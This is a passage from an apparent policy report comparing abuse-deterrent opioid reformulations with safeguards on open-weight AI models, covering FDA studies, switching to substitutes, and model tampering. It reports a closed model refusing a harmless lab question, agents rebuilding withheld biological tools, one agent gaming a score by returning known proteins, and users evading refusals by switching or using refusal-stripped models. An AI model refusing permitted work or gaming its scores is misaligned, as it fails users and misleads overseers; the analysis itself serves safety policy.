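After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found ratios from 0.90 to 1.05 in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and from 1.10 to 1.22 in the two commercial databases. They concluded that there was no overall effect. The results were better for periods when patients took no other opioid. The commercial databases then gave ratios between 1.64 and 1.85, and Medicaid gave ratios between 1.06 and 1.30. Purdue drew attention to this result, but FDA staff replied that few patients took OxyContin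 without another opioid, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020).

### Why the studies are hard to interpret

After 2010, states and police were also closing "pill mills" (clinics that sold prescriptions freely), more treatment centres were opening, and health agencies were running campaigns against opioid abuse. Opioid prescriptions peaked in 2012 and had fallen by 41% by 2019. Comparison drugs are meant to reveal such general trends.

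But if people switch from OxyContin to the comparison drug, the comparison exaggerates the fall in OxyContin abuse. Suppose 100 people abuse OxyContin and 100 abuse another painkiller, and 20 people switch from OxyContin to the other drug after the reformulation. Now 80 people abuse OxyContin and 120 abuse the other drug. Relative to the other drug, OxyContin abuse appears to have fallen by a third, although it fell by only a fifth and the total is unchanged. The rise in abuse of other strong opioids in study 3051-1 may partly reflect such switching, in which case the comparison overstates the new tablet's effect. Some people also switched to heroin.

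A change in abuse could also have come from a change in who was taking OxyContin. The FDA's advisers suspected that some doctors gave the new tablet mainly to patients they considered at risk, and that some patients asked for fast-acting oxycodone instead.

Another problem is that dividing by tablets dispensed can hide part of the reformulated tablet's effect. If people who used to crush OxyContin stop seeking prescriptions for it, pharmacies dispense fewer tablets, so both the abuse and the number it is divided by fall. Dividing by assessments avoids this, but the result depends on who comes in for an assessment. Neither number is a direct count of the people at risk of abusing OxyContin, which nobody has.

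Researchers also cannot always tell which pill someone took. A person who reports abusing "OxyContin" may have taken a generic copy. If people call generics OxyContin and the generics then disappear from pharmacies, reported abuse of OxyContin falls even if the new tablet has no effect. The questionnaire in study 3051-1 reduced this confusion with photographs and slang names. The study's baseline started in July 2008 because the mix of brand-name and generic tablets had shifted sharply earlier that year.

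Medical records are less specific, because the standard diagnostic codes single out heroin and methadone but group most prescription opioids together. *Protocol* (Janoff, Perrin and colleagues, 2016) sets out a plan for an earlier Purdue-funded study of overdoses in two health systems on the US west coast. The researchers had to infer the drug from the patient's current prescriptions. They put OxyContin and its generic copies in one category, and counted patients prescribed any of these drugs in that category even if they also had other opioid prescriptions. Staff read a sample of the records to find out how often the codes were wrong.

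### Three votes on one tablet

In September 2020 two FDA advisory committees met jointly for two days to discuss the studies. They voted on whether the reformulation had meaningfully reduced three outcomes. Awesome Capital's *FDA Panel* (2020), a blog post, gives the tallies:

- Abuse of OxyContin by non-oral routes: 20 yes, 7 no, 1 abstention.
- Overall abuse: 2 of the 28 members voted yes.
- Overdoses: 1 yes, 26 no, 1 abstention.

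Most members who voted yes on non-oral abuse cited study 3051-1, though few rated the evidence as better than moderate. The members never agreed on how large a reduction had to be to count as "meaningful", so two of them could interpret the data the same way and vote differently.

The votes are compatible because the new tablet does not stop people from swallowing it whole. Suppose 100 people abuse OxyContin, 40 by snorting or injecting and 60 only by swallowing. A 30% fall in non-oral abuse means 12 people stop snorting or injecting. If all 12 give up the drug, overall abuse falls by 12%, which would be hard to detect in data as uncertain as these. If they start swallowing the tablets instead, as committee members worried they might, overall abuse does not fall at all.

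The tablet's design affects overdoses less directly, because people can overdose on intact tablets, as the FDA's 2009 review had warned, or on another drug taken at the same time. Study 3051-4 also covered only insured patients who had received a prescription, so it could not show whether the tablet protected people who bought OxyContin on the street, who may be more likely to crush it. The result therefore counts against a claim that the tablet makes overdoses less likely for patients in general, but it is weaker evidence about the people the deterrent was meant to stop.

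Later research on patients had similar results. *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* compared patients starting a deterrent opioid with patients taking other long-acting opioids, and found no notable difference in overdoses over six months. Patients on the deterrent drugs were less likely to be diagnosed with opioid use disorder in the first six weeks, but more likely to be diagnosed over the rest of the six months.

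### What the FDA did next

The FDA had not asked the committees to vote on a new label. A month later it had not decided how to tell doctors and the public about the results, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* By then manufacturers had withdrawn or never launched most of the abuse-deterrent opioids approved since the reformulation. Those products made up only about 2% of opioid prescriptions in 2019, so even an effective deterrent could have had little direct effect on total opioid abuse.

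Some committee members wanted to replace "abuse-deterrent" with "crush-resistant", which would describe what the laboratory had measured without making a claim about abuse. The FDA's briefing document for the meeting included new evidence that the existing term misled people, from a survey of 320 prescribers. *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, reports that only a third of them knew that abuse-deterrent opioids were as addictive as others.

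The newsletter expected the FDA to issue a final decision on OxyContin. The FDA does not seem to have approved the strongest statement in its guidance for the drug, that a product "has demonstrated" a reduction in abuse in the community. The 2023 paper on study 3051-1, which Purdue funded, mentions no such approval, although Purdue would have had every reason to report one. The same two committees met again in May 2025, but the FDA's minutes (2025) show that they discussed different studies, on the risks to patients who take opioids for long periods. No opioid seems to have earned a community-level claim by late 2026, although the only evidence for this is the absence of any public report of one.

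If so, the most thoroughly studied deterrent still has a label based on what the FDA expected in 2013. Either the FDA's standard for Category 4 is very demanding, or observational data of this kind cannot meet it. Purdue's best study supports the statement that people in treatment centres reported less snorting and injecting of OxyContin. The sample wording in the FDA's guidance is broader, since it describes reduced abuse "in the community setting".

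### What a follow-up study of an AI model would need

A developer who wanted similar evidence for an open-weight model would need a count of users, a count of misuse, a comparison group and a baseline. Developers have rough user counts and can find possible comparison groups, but they largely lack misuse counts and baselines.

Downloads are the closest measure of how many people use an open model. Casper and colleagues report more than three million a month for gpt-oss-120b, so such counts are available. But one automated system can download the same file many times, and one company can serve thousands of customers from a single copy. Companies that run open models for customers could also report how many requests they handle, though this would still leave out use on private machines. The drug studies also relied on an imperfect measure, since the number of tablets dispensed is not the number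 of people at risk, but each tablet can be taken only once, while a copy of a model can be used repeatedly.

Misuse is much harder to count. People entering treatment can identify a pill from a photograph, but investigators usually can't tell from a fraudulent email or malicious software which model helped to write it. They could record the models they find on seized computers, hosting companies could report the abuse they detect, and researchers could interview people convicted of computer crimes. No system appears to routinely combine such information for open-weight models. Counts of altered models online measure tampering, and many people who download an altered model may do nothing harmful with it.

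Whether researchers can test a safeguard after release also depends on how common the harm is. Fraud and routine hacking are common enough for researchers to look for a change in their frequency. Biological attacks are so rare that the count would probably be zero both before and after a release, whether or not the safeguard worked. Data filtering, the safeguard with the strongest evidence before release, has its best laboratory results in biology, so it is also among the hardest to test afterwards. For claims about biology, a regulator would have to rely on tampering tests and trials with volunteers, and limit the wording to "expected".

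Researchers could compare a safeguarded model with existing open-weight models of similar size and ability that lack the safeguard. As with painkillers, people who find one model unhelpful can switch to another, which makes the first look safer by comparison. Comparing different kinds of misuse of the same model would partly address this problem. For example, if a developer protects a model against writing malicious software but not against writing fraudulent emails, and only the malicious software declines, that would be some evidence that the safeguard works. The OxyContin studies could have made more use of this idea by comparing swallowing with snorting, but study 3051-3 did not record how people took the drug.

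Reformulated OxyContin was easier to evaluate than an open-weight model would be, mainly because it had a clearer baseline. Purdue replaced the original tablet with one that had the same opioid and the same name, and within months almost nobody could get the old one from a pharmacy. A developer cannot withdraw old weights, and a new model usually differs from its predecessor in ability as well as safeguards, so misuse may rise after a release simply because the new model is more useful. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, which solves this problem in principle, but models of that size are probably too weak to attract many serious attackers. Releasing both versions of a powerful model for a study would give attackers the unprotected one.

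A developer could get a short baseline by offering the model on its own servers before releasing the weights, as Mistral did with Large 4 for about three weeks in October 2026. It could count harmful requests during that time and ask hosting companies to count them the same way after the release. The baseline would cover only people willing to send such requests to a company that can log them, but it would be better than having none.

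Any such plan has to be in place before the weights are released. The FDA formally required the four OxyContin studies six years after the launch, when the periods they covered had already ended. The researchers had to work with data that others had collected for other purposes. Jon Zibbell of the research institute RTI International, who voted no on non-oral abuse, complained that researchers "could have done some amazing studies" in those years. A regulator could avoid repeating this mistake by allowing a developer to make the claim only if it first names the misuse it will count, the models it will compare and the companies that will supply the data.

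## Whether users switch to a substitute

A safeguard can work as promised and still fail to reduce harm, because people who can no longer abuse one product may switch to another. The FDA's follow-up studies found less snorting and injecting of OxyContin after 2010, but they mostly measured outcomes for OxyContin alone. Economists and epidemiologists have studied what people took instead, and they disagree about how many switched to heroin.

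### How much switching it takes for deaths to rise

In a made-up example, 100 people abuse a crushable painkiller and 1% of them die of an overdose each year. The manufacturer then makes the tablet harder to crush. Sixty people keep abusing it at the same risk. Of the other 40, some stop taking opioids and the rest switch to a drug that kills 4% of its users each year.

| How many of the 40 switch | Deaths among the 60 who stay | Deaths among those who switch | Total deaths a year |
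|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Deaths rise once more than 10 of the 40 switch. If r is the yearly risk of death with the original drug and s the risk with the substitute, deaths rise when

share of leavers who switch > r / s

which is 1/4 here. The number of people who give up the tablet does not appear in the formula. A more effective deterrent drives more people away from the tablet, but the threshold stays where it was. The gain is larger if few of them switch, and the loss is larger if many do.

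The threshold depends on the risk of each drug. If 8 of the 40 switch to a substitute that kills 4% of its users a year, total deaths fall to 0.92. If dealers later start selling a stronger version that kills 10% a year, total deaths rise to 1.4, even if nobody else switches. The new tablet might also be safer for the people who stay with it. If their risk fell from 1% to 0.8% and the substitute still killed 4%, deaths would not rise until more than 13 of the 40 had switched.

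The example leaves out people who would have started on the crushable tablet but now never will. They could eventually outnumber the people who switched, but they would not appear in any survey of existing users.

### What people in treatment reported

The earliest evidence came from people entering treatment for opioid dependence. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt surveyed 2,566 of them between July 2009 and March 2012 for *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (2012). The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the new tablet's release to 12.8% by 21 months after it. The researchers also interviewed 103 people who had abused both versions, and 66% said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

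Unlike death records, the interviews are direct evidence that some people switched because the tablet changed, but they are a poor guide to how many did. Someone who gave up opioids when the tablet changed had no reason to enter a treatment centre afterwards, so the survey missed many of the people who benefited from the reformulation. It also had no comparison group, and heroin use may have been rising among people who had never used OxyContin.

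### Comparing states and dating the change

Every US state got the new tablet at the same time, so economists had no unaffected state for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They did, and the increase began immediately after the reformulation. The study found weaker evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen in those states.

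The working paper attributes "a substantial share" of the rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation, while the abstract of the published article calls the heroin epidemic "largely due" to it. The second claim is harder to support, because a comparison between states shows only that deaths rose faster in some than in others. Estimating the reformulation's share of the national rise requires assuming that it would have had no effect in a state without OxyContin misuse, and that nothing else was driving up heroin deaths in the high-misuse states in particular.

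In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) looked for the month in which trends in opioid consumption and heroin deaths changed. Such methods fit one trend before a possible turning point and another after it, then choose the date that best fits the data. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue changed the tablet, and heroin deaths began to climb a month later. They climbed faster in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. Evans and colleagues concluded that each opioid death the reformulation prevented was replaced by a heroin death. That would put switching exactly at the threshold in the example above.

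A lag of one month is surprisingly short, because the new tablet took several months to replace the old one in pharmacies. An estimated turning point can easily be off by a few months, so the tablet may still be the cause, but the timing is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

In *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, which covers a longer period than earlier work, Powell and Pacula (2020) compared overdoses in areas that were more and less exposed to the reformulation. They concluded that it had stimulated illicit drug markets to grow and evolve. A larger illicit market also endangers people who never took OxyContin, so counting only the people who switched could understate the harm. In an article published by the American Economic Association, Alpert cautioned that the reformulation might also reduce the number of people who start abusing opioids,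 a benefit that would appear only later.

In *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates*, Zhao and Sun (2026) compared states' crime and welfare records from 2001 to 2019. In their preferred model, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 116 more drug arrests per 100,000 people in 2012 and 144 more in 2015, compared with an average of 477 before the reformulation. Vehicle thefts were also higher, by 93 per 100,000 in 2016 and 156 in 2019. They found no significant effect on child maltreatment or food pantry use, and none on burglary or other theft after adjusting for existing trends.

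These results add little evidence that users switch. A percentage point is a big difference when the average misuse rate was only 0.57%. The arrest results are significant only at the lenient 10% level, and a nearly identical measure, arrests for possessing or selling drugs, shows no significant effect in the same model. The arrest figures also include marijuana arrests, and all arrests depend on what the police choose to pursue. The rise in vehicle theft, which becomes significant six years after the tablet changed, could have many other causes.

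### Falling prescriptions and rising heroin supply

Other researchers think a wider change in supply caused effects that were blamed on the reformulation. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied West Virginia, which had the highest opioid prescribing rate of any state from 2006 to 2011. Most of the opioid tablets shipped to the state were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone, so people who disliked the new OxyContin had plenty of other pills to choose from until shipments of those began to fall as well.

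The researchers asked which date best explained the shift from prescription to illicit opioids among 9,419 overdose deaths. They tested the date of the reformulation and two estimates of when shipments peaked, one based on the number of tablets and the other on their total strength. For each date, they fitted a model in which the trend could change six months later. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with complexity. Lower scores are better, and statisticians usually regard a difference of more than two points as meaningful.

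| Date tested | Score for prescription opioid deaths | Score for illicit opioid deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reformulation, third quarter of 2010 | −185.5 | −185.6 |
| Peak number of tablets, third quarter of 2011 | −188.6 | −189.4 |
| Peak total strength, fourth quarter of 2012 | −178.3 | −180.7 |

The peak in tablets fits the data best, and Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that shrinking supplies may have mattered more than the reformulation. But the reformulation fits better than the peak in total strength, so the conclusion depends on counting tablets instead of the amount of drug in them. Each model also allowed only one change in trend, although both events could have contributed. The number of tablets had fallen by 15% by the end of 2014, which seems too little to explain such a large shift on its own.

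Some evidence on individuals also suggests that OxyContin users did not switch to heroin in large numbers. Lundstrom and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and Guth, who found that most OxyContin users in their sample had moved to generic oxycodone, and that deaths from illicit opioids did not begin rising until nearly two years after the reformulation. In a national survey, people who misused OxyContin before 2010 had 58% lower odds of starting heroin than people who misused other prescription opioids. In a large sample of people screened for drug problems, use of the prescription opioids oxymorphone and buprenorphine rose after the reformulation, but heroin use did not change significantly.

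Heroin was also becoming easier to get. US border seizures suggest that shipments grew by more than half between 2012 and 2015, and users who moved to heroin told interviewers that it was cheaper and more accessible than pills. But dealers may have brought in more heroin partly to serve people who had lost their pills, so the seizure data don't establish whether the growth was an effect of the reformulation, as Powell and Pacula would say, or a separate cause, as their critics would.

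Results differed in Australia, where a tamper-resistant version of controlled-release oxycodone replaced the original in April 2014. *The effect of a potentially tamper-resistant oxycodone formulation on opioid use and harm* (Larance and colleagues, 2018) followed people who tampered with opioids and also examined national records. It found that people injected less oxycodone, and it found no sign of a move to heroin. It also found little effect on opioid use or overdoses in the population as a whole.

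Both countries' results make sense if the outcome depends on which other drugs are for sale. That also fits the finding by Evans and colleagues that heroin deaths rose most where heroin was already easy to get. Some Americans clearly moved from OxyContin to heroin, and the reformulation probably sped up a shift that was already coming. How many deaths the reformulation caused remains uncertain, and neither side has good evidence that it reduced total deaths.

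### Canada's attempt to make deterrents compulsory

If people evade a deterrent by switching to a similar pill without one, a government could require all such pills to have one. In the United States, Evans and colleagues counted five states that required insurers to cover deterrent opioids and 15 more where legislators had proposed doing so. Canada considered going further by banning the crushable versions.

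Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, analysed the parliamentary record of that debate. Purdue's Canadian company replaced OxyContin with a deterrent version, OxyNEO, in 2012, two years after the American launch and just as OxyContin's patent was expiring. Six manufacturers then began making generic copies of the crushable tablet. A ban on those copies would have protected Purdue from cheaper competition.

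Purdue promoted the new tablet heavily. It called OxyNEO "far safer" in brochures, but stated in a small-print footnote that the clinical significance of the results had not yet been established. In 2014 it ran eight half-page and full-page advertisements in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. Craig Landau, who led the company, told a House of Commons committee that OxyContin was safe and effective but that its "Achilles heel" was how easily people could crush it. In this explanation, he blamed people who tampered with the tablets and left out patients who became addicted while swallowing them as prescribed.

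Many supporters of a ban had no stake in Purdue's sales. The Canadian Pharmacists Association worried that stocking crushable tablets made pharmacies a target for robbers, and the Assembly of First Nations wanted to keep the new generics away from communities already struggling with addiction. The generic manufacturers opposed a ban, arguing that their products cost less and that, unlike Purdue, they did not promote opioids to doctors. Purdue and the generic manufacturers were both defending their sales, but the generic manufacturers had a point, since a ban would have left the market to the company with the worst record of promoting opioids.

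The proposals differed in how many substitutes they would have removed. The House committee heard from nine witnesses who favoured deterrents, five who were sceptical and four with mixed views. In 2014 it recommended only that Health Canada, the drug regulator, consider the merits of deterrents. A Senate committee wanted to require them in all prescription opioids with potential for abuse. Health Canada proposed rules in 2015, and the debate centred on oxycodone. A rule for oxycodone alone would have left people able to switch to other prescription opioids, and even the Senate committee's version would not have affected heroin.

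The Liberal government dropped the rules in 2016. Kevin Sorenson, a Conservative member of parliament, then introduced a bill to require deterrents, but it failed in 2017. Opponents doubted that deterrents would reduce harm, because users could get round them or switch drugs, and some argued that people already addicted were safer with pharmaceutical pills than with street drugs. Health Canada's officials had said earlier that they knew of no generic tablets being diverted to illegal use. They also said their legal framework covered risks to the patients a drug was intended for, not risks to others who might abuse it. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues had access only to what politicians and witnesses said in public, so they cannot fully explain why the proposals failed. The Liberals' reversal is especially puzzling, because in opposition they had recommended replacing the generics with OxyNEO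 in some federal programmes.

### What a misuser can use instead of a safeguarded model

For AI models, the most obvious substitute is another model. In Mistral's own test, its Large 4 refused far more malicious hacking requests than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is also free to download. A user whose request Large 4 refuses can try DeepSeek-V4-Pro without tampering with either model.

Honest users already switch models when one refuses. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researcher Bede Constantinides describes asking several models a laboratory technique question about saponin, a soap-like substance that helps remove human DNA from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, for between 4 and 99 cents each. A molecular biologist marked their answers between 60% and 85%, and gave 75% to the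 answer from Claude Opus 5, an earlier closed model.

This was a single harmless question with a single marker, but it shows how little effort it takes to switch. Constantinides reached the open models through OpenRouter, an online service that offers many companies' models, so he didn't need powerful hardware of his own. He advises biologists whose work triggers a refusal to keep a backup model, and a misuser could do the same.

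### Rebuilding a tool from its description

A misuser may also be able to build a substitute. Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but withhold the program and weights, partly to prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, AI models that write and run programs on their own, could recreate such tools from the descriptions in the papers.

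They chose three tools. One, which they do not name, is a closed product that designs drug-like molecules. ProteinMPNN takes the shape of a protein's backbone and proposes a chain of amino acids that would fold into it. RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein structures. Each agent received either the abstract or the full text of the paper about the tool, along with suitable training data. It then had 12 hours on one modest processor, without internet access, to write and train its own version.

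The researchers scored each copy on one main task as a percentage of the original's score. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | Molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

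An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents optimised for the measure being scored, whereas the original developers also cared about other things. For the molecular design tool, the measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may still be useless as a drug. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score on RFdiffusion3 is not a success either, because its program returned known proteins instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts at RFdiffusion3 reached about 60%, but almost none of their structures contained beta sheets, one of the two main building patterns of natural proteins.

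Withholding details made little difference. The agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper and 92.2% with the full paper. Some of them may have remembered the tool from training, since its code is public. A program that screened the agents' working notes found clear or possible signs of such memory in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of the 24 at the closed tool. The closed tool's result is therefore more worrying for a developer who relies on secrecy, even though its task was easy.

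An attempt cost about $13 on average for the molecular design tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. These prices exclude the work of finding and cleaning the training data, which the researchers supplied. The tools are also small, and larger ones would cost far more to train. The failures on RFdiffusion3 may be partly due to the small budget, because the developers' own training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same type of processor.

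Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight models, so no company can stop people from using them for this kind of work. The researchers also wanted to test Claude Fable 5, a more advanced closed model, but it refused the task. They continued with four models that did not refuse, just as someone seeking to misuse a model would.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in an issue brief that agents may also help users find alternative tools and ways of working that avoid existing safeguards. Users would then not need to know which substitutes exist. The test did not cover this, because the researchers told each agent what to build.

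### What an available substitute does to a safeguard's value

Tests of tamper resistance measure the cost of undoing a safeguard. A misuser, however, can choose between doing that and getting the same ability elsewhere. If T is the cost of tampering and S the cost of the substitute, a misuser who knows about both pays

the smaller of T and S

Suppose a developer improves a safeguard so that undoing it costs $10,000 instead of $100. If a comparable model without the safeguard costs $50 to use, someone who wants to misuse the model will pay $50 before and after the improvement. The stronger safeguard is a technical achievement, but it doesn't protect anyone from that person. A regulator therefore needs to know the cost of using a substitute as well as the cost of tampering.

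All of this shows that substitutes exist, but it doesn't show that misusers switch to them. Constantinides had a legitimate question, and the agents in the rebuilding test worked for safety researchers. Evidence about real misusers is scarce because a developer that refuses a request cannot see where the person goes next. There is no AI equivalent of the treatment surveys, death certificates and federal database of pill shipments that researchers have for OxyContin, and even with those sources they still disagree about where its users went.

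It is also hard to predict from the drug record whether people who misuse AI models will switch to another one. People who depend on opioids fall ill when they stop, which gives them a strong reason to find a replacement. Someone who asks a model for help with a crime out of curiosity or on impulse may give up after a refusal. Someone who makes a living from fraud probably will not, and changing models is much easier than finding a heroin dealer. A safeguard may therefore stop many casual misusers but few determined ones, though no study has measured either group.

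Substitution is less dangerous with AI in one respect. Heroin was deadlier than the pills it replaced, so switching could push deaths above their original level. A substitute model is usually no more capable than the model it replaces, because misusers would already have been using a more capable one. Switching therefore cancels the safeguard's benefit but adds no further harm. The main exception is when someone leaves a company's monitored service to run a model on a private machine.

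### When a safeguard on one model still helps

A safeguard is most valuable on a model that is clearly better than the alternatives at the dangerous task. Suppose 100 people try to misuse an unprotected model and 10 succeed. The developer then adds a safeguard that nobody can undo, and all 100 move to the next-best model. If 9 of them succeed with that model, the safeguard has prevented one success. If only 2 succeed, it has prevented 8.

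Once another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker protection, the first model loses its lead, and its safeguard stops making a difference to determined misusers even though it is as tamper-resistant as it was at release. The baseline for claims about added risk changes too. The lead must also be in the relevant skill. If a model is ahead in general but average at biology, misusers interested in biology have little reason to care whether it refuses.

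The other favourable case is one in which all the leading developers adopt the safeguard. Suppose four open-weight models are equally capable. If three of the developers add a safeguard, misusers can use the fourth model and nothing changes. Misusers have to use something weaker only once the fourth developer adds one too. Until then, the first three developers are at a disadvantage, because their models are less useful to some honest customers, including biologists such as Constantinides, who can switch as easily as misusers can.

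A developer acting alone therefore has little commercial reason to go first, which is an argument for a common rule like the one Canada considered. Unlike Canada's, this rule would have to apply in several countries, because the developers of Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 are in the United States, France and China. It also could not remove models that people have already downloaded, whereas Canada could have taken crushable tablets off pharmacy shelves and the supply would have run out. Misusers would keep the best unprotected model released before the rule took effect, so the rule would achieve almost nothing at first and would become more valuable as newer models surpassed that one.

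## What happens when a safeguard is defeated after release

Some people who could no longer crush OxyContin moved to Opana ER, an extended-release tablet of the opioid oxymorphone. After its manufacturer, Endo, made that tablet harder to crush too, many people who had been snorting it began to inject it. The FDA eventually asked Endo to stop selling the drug. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights in the same way, so a developer has to plan for a safeguard's failure before release.

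### A harder tablet without a deterrence label

The FDA approved Opana ER in 2006. Four years later Endo applied to replace it with a version containing polyethylene oxide, the polymer that also hardens reformulated OxyContin. The agency approved the new tablet as a painkiller in December 2011 but refused to let the label describe it as deterring abuse, according to *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (Fields, 2017), a set of presentations by FDA staff. Endo switched to the new version in early 2012.

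Opana ER brought in $384 million in 2011, and generic copies of the crushable version threatened those sales. Endo petitioned the FDA to find that it had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, the kind of finding that later protected OxyContin. GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics* reported that Endo cited company data showing 79% less abuse of the new tablet than of the generics.

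In May 2013, the FDA refused to remove generic Opana from the market. According to HCPLive's *FDA Refuses to Remove Generic Opana from Market*, the agency found that people could easily prepare the new tablet for injection. It also saw some evidence that injection made up a larger share of abuse than it had with the original. This is consistent with Endo's figure, because total abuse of a tablet can fall while the remaining abuse becomes more dangerous.

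Endo asked for a deterrence label again in 2013 and 2016. Its best evidence was a study in which 38 recreational opioid users snorted the drug. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, they gave plain oxymorphone powder an average peak score of 87.8 and the manipulated tablet 70.3. That 17.5-point drop is a respectable result, covering 46% of the distance from 87.8 to the neutral score of 50. An FDA pharmacologist concluded that the result predicted less snorting. Snorting did fall, but the study hadn't tested what people would do instead.

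### From snorting to injecting

Only about a tenth of swallowed oxymorphone reaches the bloodstream, so a tablet has to contain far more of the drug than an injection would. People who could no longer snort Opana ER therefore had a strong reason to inject it rather than swallow it. Oxycodone works much better by mouth, which may explain why poison centres saw no similar shift to injection after OxyContin's reformulation, even though both tablets contain the same polymer.

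Fields and her colleagues compared abuse before and after the change:

| Group | Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-centre calls about abuse of Opana ER | Snorting or inhaling | 98 of 290 (34%) | 39 of 190 (21%) |
| Poison-centre calls about abuse of Opana ER | Injection | 19 of 290 (7%) | 53 of 190 (28%) |
| People entering treatment who had abused Opana ER in the past month | Injection | 17.2% | 38.1% |

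The earlier calls cover two years and the later ones three, so the yearly total fell from 145 to about 63, while calls about injection rose from about 10 a year to 18. Doctors were also prescribing less Opana ER by then, which probably explains part of the fall. A company that counted only total abuse could have presented these figures as a success.

Data from a third source, a questionnaire for people being assessed for drug problems, can easily mislead because the mix of states changed. Tennessee's share of the assessments rose from 2.3% to 12.1%, while New Mexico's fell from 27.5% to 3%. Before the reformulation, 8.5% of the people assessed in Tennessee had recently abused Opana ER, compared with 0.1% in New Mexico, so the overall rate of Opana ER abuse would have risen even if nobody had changed their habits. FDA staff therefore repeated the analysis with only the 53 sites that had reported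 in every quarter, and still found the shift towards injection.

The staff saw "compelling" evidence that the reformulation had caused this shift. They were less sure that it had made injection of Opana ER more common. Injection had begun to rise before the reformulation, and people injected the crushable generics at similar rates. Much of the increase also came from a few areas, particularly in Appalachia.

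The deterrent ingredient also created a new danger. In 2012, 15 people in north-eastern Tennessee developed a disorder in which small clots form in the blood vessels and red blood cells break apart. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared patients who didn't have sepsis with people who didn't have the disorder. Seven of the 8 patients had injected Opana ER, versus 8 of the 28 others.

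FDA scientists later injected the tablet's inactive ingredients into guinea pigs and saw similar damage, which they attributed mainly to the polyethylene oxide. It remains unclear why people who injected other tablets containing polyethylene oxide rarely developed the disorder. By 2018 the FDA was asking companies to address the safety of snorting or injecting a tablet's inactive ingredients.

### The outbreak in Scott County

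Between November 2014 and November 2015, health officials diagnosed HIV in 181 people in an outbreak centred on Scott County, in rural southern Indiana. Brooks (2017) reported in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER* that 131 of 148 early clients of the county's syringe programme were injecting Opana ER, while 25 were injecting heroin.

CDC researchers held focus groups with 31 people who injected drugs and interviewed 25 people privately. Seventeen of the focus group participants and 10 of the interviewees said they had HIV. Some, including one who said "I'd rather snort than shoot," had snorted the original Opana ER and started injecting only when they could no longer crush the tablets.

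The drug's effect wore off quickly, so most people who injected it did so three to seven times a day. They needed two to four injections each time, or 6 to 28 a day, partly because the gelling ingredient made a dose too bulky for a single injection. A tablet could cost $200, so people pooled their money, split a quarter of a tablet and shared equipment.

Only some of these causes came from the reformulation. Oxymorphone was just as strong and short-acting in the old tablet, and the outbreak also required HIV to reach a group of people who shared equipment. The researchers interviewed only people who were injecting, so they could not tell how many others had given up the drug when they could no longer snort it. Brooks concluded only that some features of the new tablet had unintentionally increased the risk of infection.

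The threshold for switching drugs also applies to switching routes. If injecting is ten times as dangerous as snorting, total harm rises once more than a tenth of the people who stop snorting start to inject. If injecting spreads an infectious disease, the threshold can be even lower, because each person who starts injecting may infect others. A regulator who asks only whether a deterrent reduces snorting would miss this added harm.

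A safeguard on an AI model could have a similar effect. When a model refuses a request, the user can download a version whose refusals someone else has removed. They may have wanted help only with one task, such as testing their own company's network, but they now have a model that will also help with fraud. This is more likely if the original model often refuses harmless requests. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so for now the comparison is only a reason to check for it.

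### Five years from launch to withdrawal

In March 2017, FDA advisers voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the benefits of reformulated Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* reported that some advisers wanted the tablet off the market, while others thought strict prescribing limits might be enough.

On 8 June 2017, the FDA asked Endo to stop selling Opana ER and said it would otherwise move to withdraw the drug's approval (FDA, 2017). This was the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed on 6 July (Brennan, 2017).

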